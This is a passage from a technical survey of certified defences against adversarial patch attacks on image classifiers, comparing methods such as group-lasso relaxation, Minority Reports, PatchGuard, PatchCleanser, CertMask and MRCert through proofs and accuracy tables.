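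Proof sharing works surprisingly often. One test, on an MNIST network trained to be robust, used random 2 by 2 patches of arbitrary content and faint changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. The box for the faint changes contained the ranges for 61% of the patches after the first layer and 83% by the fifth. Proof sharing is harder in convolutional networks, because their early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, so the effects of patches in different places don't overlap much.

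Fischer and colleagues' method for following the patch also tracks some dependencies between neurons. It represents each output as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns. In the earlier example, both neurons have the form 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting one from the other removes e, so the method finds the true margin of 0.5. Reusing proofs doesn't remove the need to consider every position, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes certified patch defences as having to do so.

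### Covering all positions in one calculation

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, include the patch position in the optimisation. They divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels and allow the attacker to change up to k of them. The Euclidean size of the change within each chosen group (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) can be at most ε. They then look for the largest possible lead of a given rival class over the correct one. If that lead can't be positive, no allowed change can make the rival win.

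To make the problem easier to solve, they rewrite each ReLU as conditions on its input v and output y: y is at least 0, y is at least v, and y(y − v) = 0. They collect the products of neuron values in a matrix and keep several conditions that true products must satisfy, but drop the requirement that the entries be actual products. This technique, called a semidefinite relaxation, allows some combinations of values that the network can't produce, so the calculated lead may be too high but never too low.

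The program still has to choose which groups to change, which is slow. The table compares three simpler limits that could replace this choice. For ε = 0.1, it shows how much each limit lets the attacker change two groups equally when only one should change. It also gives the average increase in the calculated lead compared with choosing groups exactly.

| Limit on the changes | Change allowed in each of two groups | Average increase |
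|---|---|---|
| Every group may change by ε | 0.100 | 92.82% |
| Changes across the whole image have a Euclidean size of at most kε | 0.071 | 20.76% |
| Sizes of the group changes add up to at most kε (group lasso) | 0.050 | 0.34% |

The group-lasso limit works best because spreading the change over several groups leaves less for each one. It took 0.08 seconds on the largest network in the timing test, compared with 116 seconds when the program chose groups exactly. But when k is more than 1, it lets the attacker put the whole allowance of kε into a single group. Adding the limit of ε per group would prevent this and keep the guarantee valid.

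The 0.34% figure leaves out the error from relaxing the ReLUs, because it compares the group-lasso result with a calculation that already uses the semidefinite relaxation. It also comes from 50 MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, which labelled only 52% of images correctly.

Nakagawa and colleagues then tested full-size MNIST images, divided into groups of four pixels, with k = 1. They used 100 images per network and tried to rule out one chosen rival class for each image. The networks had either two hidden layers of 20 neurons or three of 100. The table compares group lasso with two established verification methods, bounded MILP and CROWN.

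| Network | ε | Group lasso | Bounded MILP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 × 20, adversarial training | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 47% |
| 3 × 100, ordinary training | 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 × 100, adversarial training | 0.30 | 69% | 0% | 4% |

The established methods were tested on a stronger guarantee, which allowed changes across the whole image, so their lower rates on the adversarially trained networks don't show that they would do worse on the same patch problem. A fairer comparison would run them once for each group. With groups of four pixels, an MNIST image has 196 groups, so this would take 196 runs per image when k = 1. When k = 10, there are more than 10^16 combinations, and a method that handles them all in one calculation becomes much more useful. Group lasso verified 80% of images at k = 10 on the smaller adversarially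 trained network.

The threat model is also much narrower than an ordinary patch test. A 2 by 2 patch fits in 729 positions on an MNIST image, but only 196 of them coincide with a group. The allowed changes are also faint. With ε = 0.10, an attacker who changes all four pixels equally can change each by only 0.05, while turning four black pixels white would need an ε of 2. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.6% that covers arbitrary patch content at all 729 positions and every rival class, but only for networks trained to have tight bounds.

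The group-lasso calculation gives a margin as well as a yes or no, so it can also support a guarantee about confidence. For images that only group lasso could verify, the correct class led the chosen rival by at least 1.69 on average. If all nine rivals had that margin, the guaranteed confidence would be only 0.38. For images that every method verified, the average was 10.94, which on the same assumption would guarantee a confidence above 0.999. An actual guarantee would require repeating the calculation for the other eight rivals.

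## How do defences use occlusion to guarantee a prediction?

If a plain grey mask hides an adversarial patch completely, it overwrites every pixel that the attacker changed. Write x ⊖ M for image x with mask M over it. If M covers the patch that turned x into x', then

x' ⊖ M = x ⊖ M

When a mask covers the whole patch, the clean and attacked images become identical, so the network computes the same logits for both. A defender can therefore run the network on a finite set of masked images instead of solving the hard problem of bounding its output over everything the patch could contain.

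The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so these defences mask the image in many places and compare the predictions. The masks have to be large and numerous enough that every possible patch fits under at least one of them. Some defences offer certified detection, which guarantees either the correct label or an alarm, while others offer certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label.

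### A cluster of predictions the attacker can't change

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) first measured how large a patch has to be to fool undefended networks. They used 28 by 28 pixel images of digits from MNIST and clothing from Fashion MNIST. For each image, they picked a very unlikely label at random and tried to make the network predict it, optimising the patch at every position for up to 150 gradient steps.

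| Side of patch | Share of image | Success, MNIST | Success, Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 px | 2.0% | 19% | 27% |
| 5 px | 3.2% | – | 50% |
| 6 px | 4.6% | 45% | 60% |
| 8 px | 8.2% | 80% | – |

An attacker who would accept any wrong label would do at least as well. Success also depended on the patch's position. On the MNIST images where a 6-pixel patch could succeed, it did so at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions. Training the networks on images with a random square blanked out again gave little protection.

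The defence assumes a patch of at most 5 by 5 pixels. It slides a 7 by 7 grey mask across the image one pixel at a time, giving a 22 by 22 grid of 484 predictions. The mask is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, so it hides the whole patch in a 3 by 3 block of the grid. The attacker can't affect those nine predictions.

The simplest version of the defence examines all 400 such blocks. If the nine predictions in a block agree, the block counts as a vote for that label. Otherwise, the block is not counted. If all the votes are for one label, the defence returns that label. If two labels receive votes, the defence raises an alarm.

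If all 400 blocks vote for the correct label on the clean image, at least one will still do so wherever the attacker puts the patch, because it contains only predictions that the patch can't affect. Any vote for another label then triggers the alarm. But if a block abstains on the clean image, the attacker could place the patch there and might control all the remaining votes, so the defence can't certify that image.

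The full version is less strict. It drops the lowest of a block's nine confidences in a label and counts a vote for that label if the other eight average at least a threshold τ. A lower threshold reduces abstentions, so the defence certifies more images, but it also causes more false alarms, which count as errors in clean accuracy.

| Threshold | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, certified | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified |
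|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Middle | 90.6% | 62.1% | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| High | 92.4% | 43.8% | 99.4% | 64.2% |

McCoyd and colleagues compare these figures with the 30.3% that Chiang's team certified on CIFAR10 with interval bounds. McCoyd's figures are higher, but the guarantee is weaker because an alarm counts as a success, while Chiang's method must always return the correct label.

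The guarantee also has a gap at the image border, because nine masks hide a patch only if it is at least two pixels from the edge. In a corner, only one of the 484 masks hides the patch completely, so the protected block doesn't exist. The gap affects 176 of the 576 patch positions on an MNIST image. Letting the mask overhang each edge by two pixels would close it, but would probably lower certified accuracy slightly, since more blocks would have to vote correctly.

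When McCoyd and colleagues trained the network without masked images, the defence became almost useless. Including masked images in training changed accuracy on unmasked images by at most 0.3 percentage points.

### Masking features in a single pass

Running a network 484 times on a tiny image takes a lot of computation, and the number of runs grows quickly with resolution. *PatchGuard* needs only one forward pass because it masks the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

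A convolutional network computes a grid of local features, each of which depends on one square region of the image, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, this region is 483 pixels wide, wider than the image, so even a small patch can affect most of the features. PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields, such as BagNet-17, where they are 17 pixels wide.

Along one axis, a receptive field r pixels wide overlaps a patch p pixels wide if its left edge is in one of p + r − 1 positions. If neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the patch reaches at most

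w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For BagNet-17, r is 17, s is 8 and a 224-pixel image has 26 × 26 = 676 features.

| Side of patch | w | Features reached | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 px | 6 | 36 | 5% |
| 96 px | 14 | 196 | 29% |
| 192 px | 26 | 676 | 100% |

Each feature contributes some evidence for every class, and an ordinary network adds up these contributions. An attacker who controls a few features can therefore win by making them enormous. PatchGuard sets negative contributions to zero, finds the w by w window with the most evidence for each class, removes that window and adds up the rest. In a small invented example with five features in a row and a window one feature wide, the attacker controls the third feature of a dog photograph:

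| Class | Evidence from the five features | Plain sum | Sum without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, 5, 0, 4, 4 | 17 | 12 |
| Cat | 1, 0, 100, 1, 0 | 102 | 2 |

The proof compares the most evidence a wrong class can keep with the least the correct class can keep. Suppose a wrong class has evidence t outside the attacked window, and the attacker puts evidence e inside it. The defence removes the window with the most evidence for that class, which holds at least e, so at most t remains. In the worst case for the correct class, the attacker reduces its evidence in the attacked window to zero, and the defence then removes the window with the most remaining evidence. If what is left still exceeds t for every wrong class and every possible attacked window, no patch can change the label. All these sums use features of the clean image, so the check doesn't require running an attack.

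On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, this defence had 95.0% clean accuracy and 86.7% certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch. Against a 96-pixel patch, these fell to 91.1% and 50.7%. A patch that size can cover the whole object, so the certified images must contain enough evidence elsewhere. With only ten classes, some of that evidence may come from the background, such as the sky around a parachute.

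With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy was only 54.6% and certified accuracy 26.0% against the 32-pixel patch. Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive fields, since without the defence BagNet-17 reaches 56.5% and ResNet-50 reaches 76.1%. Larger receptive fields improve clean accuracy, but the patch can then affect more features. On ImageNette, 33-pixel fields raised clean accuracy to 96.3% but slightly lowered certified accuracy, to 86.0%.

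### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* returns to masking pixels, so it works with any classifier. It uses fewer, larger masks than *Minority Reports* and guarantees the correct label instead of an alarm.

The mask size follows from a count. Along one axis of a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch has 193 possible starting positions. A mask m pixels wide hides the patch completely at m − 31 of them. With six masks per axis, 6 × (m − 31) must be at least 193, so the masks have to be 64 pixels wide. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks per axis, the smallest sufficient mask is

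m = p − 1 + ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

Six masks per axis make 36 masks. These can form 630 different pairs, so there are 666 one-mask and two-mask copies in total. Using more masks allows each one to be smaller, but the number of copies rises steeply.

| Masks per axis | Side of mask | Share of image under one mask | One-mask and two-mask copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 px | 18.4% | 45 |
| 6 | 64 px | 8.2% | 666 |
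| 12 | 48 px | 4.6% | 10,440 |

According to *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the defence first classifies the uncovered image and all the one-mask copies. If a one-mask copy has a different label from the uncovered image, the defence adds each mask to that copy as a second mask. If every resulting two-mask copy keeps the new label, the defence returns that label. If no one-mask copy passes this test, the defence returns the label of the uncovered image.

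In the following invented example, an attacker has put a toaster patch on a photograph of a dog. The defence uses four masks, A to D, and mask B hides the patch. Without a mask, the classifier labels the image "toaster".

| First mask | Label with one mask | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toaster | toaster | dog | cat | toaster |
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
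| C | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| D | toaster | toaster | dog | cat | toaster |

The copies masked with B and C get labels other than "toaster", so both go to the second round. The C copy fails because adding B changes its label to "dog". The B copy passes, so the defence returns "dog".

The guarantee applies to every image for which the classifier correctly labels all two-mask copies when there is no patch. A pair can use the same mask twice, so the classifier must also label the one-mask copies correctly. To prove the guarantee, let B be any mask that hides the patch.

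A copy with a wrong label always fails the second round, because adding B to it hides the patch and the network labels the resulting two-mask copy correctly. If the uncovered image has the correct label, every copy with a different label therefore fails, and the defence returns the correct label. If the uncovered image has a wrong label, the copy under B has a different label, because B hides the patch and the network labels that copy correctly. The patch stays hidden when any second mask is added, so this copy passes and the defence returns its correct label.

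If the classifier gives all the copies of an ordinary image the same label, prediction takes 37 forward passes, one on the unmasked image and 36 on copies with a single mask. Checking the guarantee takes all 666 forward passes.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet for the transformer ViT-B/16. Certified accuracy was 66.4% for patches covering 1% of the image, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%. Clean accuracy stayed close to 84%, within about a point of the same network without a defence. Tripling the patch's area lowered certified accuracy by about 7 percentage points, much less than PatchGuard's drop from 32.3% to 19.7%.

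### Training on the worst masks

One wrong label among an image's 666 copies loses the guarantee, so high average accuracy on the copies isn't enough. If a network were right on 99.9% of copies and its errors were independent, it would get all 666 right on only 51% of images. Real errors cluster on difficult images, so the true figure would differ.

PatchCleanser's networks were trained with Cutout's random masks. If only one of the 630 mask pairs makes the network fail on an image, random masking will rarely select it. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* instead trains on the pair that causes the highest loss, using the 71-pass greedy search described earlier to find it. This resembles adversarial training, but the search needs no gradient steps on the masks' content because they have a plain fill.

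In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, a transformer trained with greedily chosen masks had a certified accuracy of 64.9% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, while one trained with random masks had 62.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.4%. The gain in certified accuracy is modest for the extra training required, and the comparison doesn't establish that the two networks were otherwise identical.

### Is one round of masks enough?

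CertMask uses a single round of masking. It places its masks so that k of them, usually six, cover each possible patch position. If all the masked copies get the same label, CertMask returns it. If the labels differ and one appears exactly k times, it returns that one, assuming those are the k copies in which a mask hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

The ViT-B/16 version had a reported certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

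The published proofs show that k masks cover every patch. They don't show that the voting rule then returns the correct label, and the rule can fail to do so. For a 32-pixel patch, CertMask uses 48-pixel masks spaced so that six cover each patch position. If the attacker uses a 16-pixel patch instead, 24 masks cover it. The correct label then appears at least 24 times instead of six, so the "exactly k" rule doesn't select it. If the attacker controls the other masked copies of the image, the most common label will be wrong. The rule can also fail with a 32-pixel patch if a seventh mask hides enough of the patch to restore the correct label.

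No other voting rule could fully fix this. Suppose an attacker puts a patch on the left of a dog photograph, so that six copies get the label "dog" and the rest get "toaster". A second attacker puts a patch on the right of a toaster photograph, so that the same six copies get the label "dog". The two sets of predictions are identical, so no rule based on them can return the correct label for both photographs. Real patches may not give an attacker that much control, but these proofs have to cover attackers who have it. PatchCleanser's second round provides the extra information needed to tell the two cases apart.

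CertMask's ablation suggests that its certified accuracy measures agreement among one-mask copies of an image. Repeating one set of masks six times adds no information, because identical copies get identical predictions. Certified accuracy for a 3% patch was 78.6% with either one set or six repeats.

The efficiency claim also needs qualifying, because CertMask uses many more masks than PatchCleanser. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, CertMask's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies for every image. PatchCleanser takes 37 passes when the predictions on the masked copies agree and fewer than 700 at worst.

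### What one round can guarantee

Agreement among the one-mask copies does guarantee detection if every one-mask copy of the clean image has the correct label. The defence raises an alarm whenever a copy's label differs from that of the uncovered image. If a patch gives the uncovered image a wrong label, the copy whose mask hides the patch still has the correct one, so the labels differ and the defence raises an alarm.

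This test can't certify an image if even one clean copy has a wrong label. An attacker could put the patch where that copy's mask hides it, then try to make the network give the unmasked image and all the other copies the same wrong label. HiCert, a detector that Zhou and colleagues proposed in December 2025, uses the network's confidence in its predicted label to certify many of these images.

HiCert sets a confidence limit and certifies an image if all its wrongly labelled covered copies fall below that limit. It raises an alarm if any covered copy has a different label from the uncovered image or a confidence below the limit. If a patch on a certified image produces a wrong label, the copy that hides the patch is identical to the same copy of the clean image. This copy triggers the alarm because it has either the correct label, which differs from the one the patch produced, or a wrong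 label with confidence below the limit.

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 9.1 percentage points for ViP, an earlier detector, and 0.1 for HiCert. HiCert can also certify images that the network misclassifies without a patch, so that adding a patch can't prevent a warning about them.

Certified accuracy alone is a poor way to rank such detectors. If the limit were set at 1, every copy would fall below it, so the detector would certify every image but also raise an alarm on every image. A fair comparison must also include the share of clean images that pass without an alarm.

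### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's guarantee starts from a clean image, which suits a laboratory test. After deployment, the system has only the camera's image, which may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser may recover the correct label from a patched image, but it can't certify that image. Certification requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, and the copy that hides the patch gets a different one.

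MRCert adds more masks to solve this. If an image appears clean, MRCert certifies its label if every copy with up to three masks gets the same label as the uncovered image. If an image appears to carry a patch, MRCert looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any three more are added. One mask can hide the existing patch, and the others allow for the possibility that the camera's image differs from the clean one by another patch. The certificate means that the returned label is the one MRCert would have given the clean image, provided the camera's image has at most one patch.

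Zhou's team attacked 500 ImageNet images and compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The table gives shares of the resulting images, including those on which the attack failed.

| Outcome | 16 px patch | 32 px patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no defence | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct label, PatchCURE | 67.6% | 62.2% |
| Correct label, MRCert | 62.4% | 49.0% |
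| Correct label with certificate, PatchCURE | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Correct label with certificate, MRCert | 44.2% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE recovers the correct label for more attacked images than MRCert does, but a user can't tell which ones. MRCert gets fewer right, but it identifies about half of those at 32 pixels. MRCert took 34 hours to check the whole ImageNet validation set on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou's team report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser, so the extra masks don't make MRCert slower in practice.

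### Several labels at once

Some applications need only a short list of candidates. PatchGuard can certify that the correct class stays among the five highest-scoring classes if at most four wrong classes can score higher. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, certifying the top five classes instead of only the top one raised certified accuracy from 26.0% to 52.9%.

Some images have several correct labels, such as "dog" and "ball". *PatchDEMUX* (2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defence to each. Suppose a patch over the dog can remove only "dog" and a patch over the ball can remove only "ball". One patch can't be in both places, so the attacker can remove at most one of the two labels. Checking each patch position separately accounts for this, which gives a stronger guarantee from the same predictions than counting both labels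 as at risk.

### Guarantees and accuracy compared

The next table compares defences at similar patch sizes, 2.4% of the image for CIFAR10 and 2% for ImageNet. It shows the best reported version of PatchGuard for each dataset and Minority Reports at its middle threshold.

| Defence | Guarantee | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
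| Interval bounds | Correct label | 47.8% | 30.3% | – | – |
| Minority Reports | Correct label or alarm | 90.6% | 62.1% | – | – |
| PatchGuard | Correct label | 84.6% | 57.7% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B/16 | Correct label | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | Correct label | – | – | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Correct label, with a certificate for some patched images | – | – | 81.3% | 39.5% |
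| CertMask, ViT-B/16 | Correct label claimed, but not proved | 98.8% | 96.4% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Part of the progress comes from better classifiers. The same PatchCleanser method certifies 53.0% of ImageNet images with a ResNet and 62.1% with ViT-B/16. Minority Reports used a small network trained only on CIFAR10, while the later defences started from networks trained on ImageNet. The masks from Minority Reports might do much better with a current classifier.

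On ImageNet, MRCert correctly classifies and certifies 39.5% of clean images. The share falls to 15.6% for a stronger guarantee, that MRCert will also certify every patched version of the image. The drop is proportionally smaller on easier tasks such as ImageNette, where the share falls from 89.6% to 66.7%.

### When the assumptions fail

All these defences need a maximum patch size in advance. PatchCleanser's 36 masks of 64 pixels cover every 32-pixel patch, but no single mask would fully cover a 40-pixel patch in about a third of its positions. The proof doesn't apply to those positions, although the defence may still work there.

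Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. In *PatchGuard*, a window sized for a 3% patch on ImageNette gave 87.1% certified accuracy when the real patch covered 1%, compared with 89.0% for a window of the right size. The drop was larger on CIFAR10, where using a window sized for a 6.2% patch when the real one covered 0.4% reduced certified accuracy from 63.8% to 52.8%.

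As with interval bounds, a guarantee for square patches doesn't extend to long strips of the same area. Defenders can change the shape of the masks if they know what shape of patch to expect, or use larger masks that contain every patch shape they want to guard against.

Several small patches are harder to handle than one large one, because a single mask may not cover them all. PatchCleanser can guarantee the label against two patches if the model correctly classifies every copy of the image with up to four masks. On ImageNet, this condition holds for only 15.6% of images with two 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE can certify 53.4% against one patch of that size. PatchCURE certified no images against two 48-pixel patches. These masks are even less able to cover thin bars scattered across the image, like those Gupta and colleagues used.

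As with solver-based proofs, a guaranteed label doesn't guarantee a high confidence, but PatchCleanser's two-mask copies can support a separate guarantee about confidence. For each class c, the defence could calculate

S(c) = max over M₁ of [ min over M₂ of p_c(x' ⊖ M₁ ⊖ M₂) ]

where p_c is the softmax probability of class c. Let L be the lowest confidence in the correct class over all the two-mask copies of the clean image. If M₁ hides the patch, every value in the inner minimum comes from a clean copy, so the correct class scores at least L. For a wrong class, choosing an M₂ that hides the patch leaves a clean copy, where that class has a probability of at most 1 − L. If L is 0.80, the correct class therefore scores at least 0.80 and every other class at most 0.20, whatever the patch contains. This is a guarantee about the defence's own score, calculated from up to 666 masked copies. The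 classifier's confidence on the uncovered, patched image can still be close to zero.
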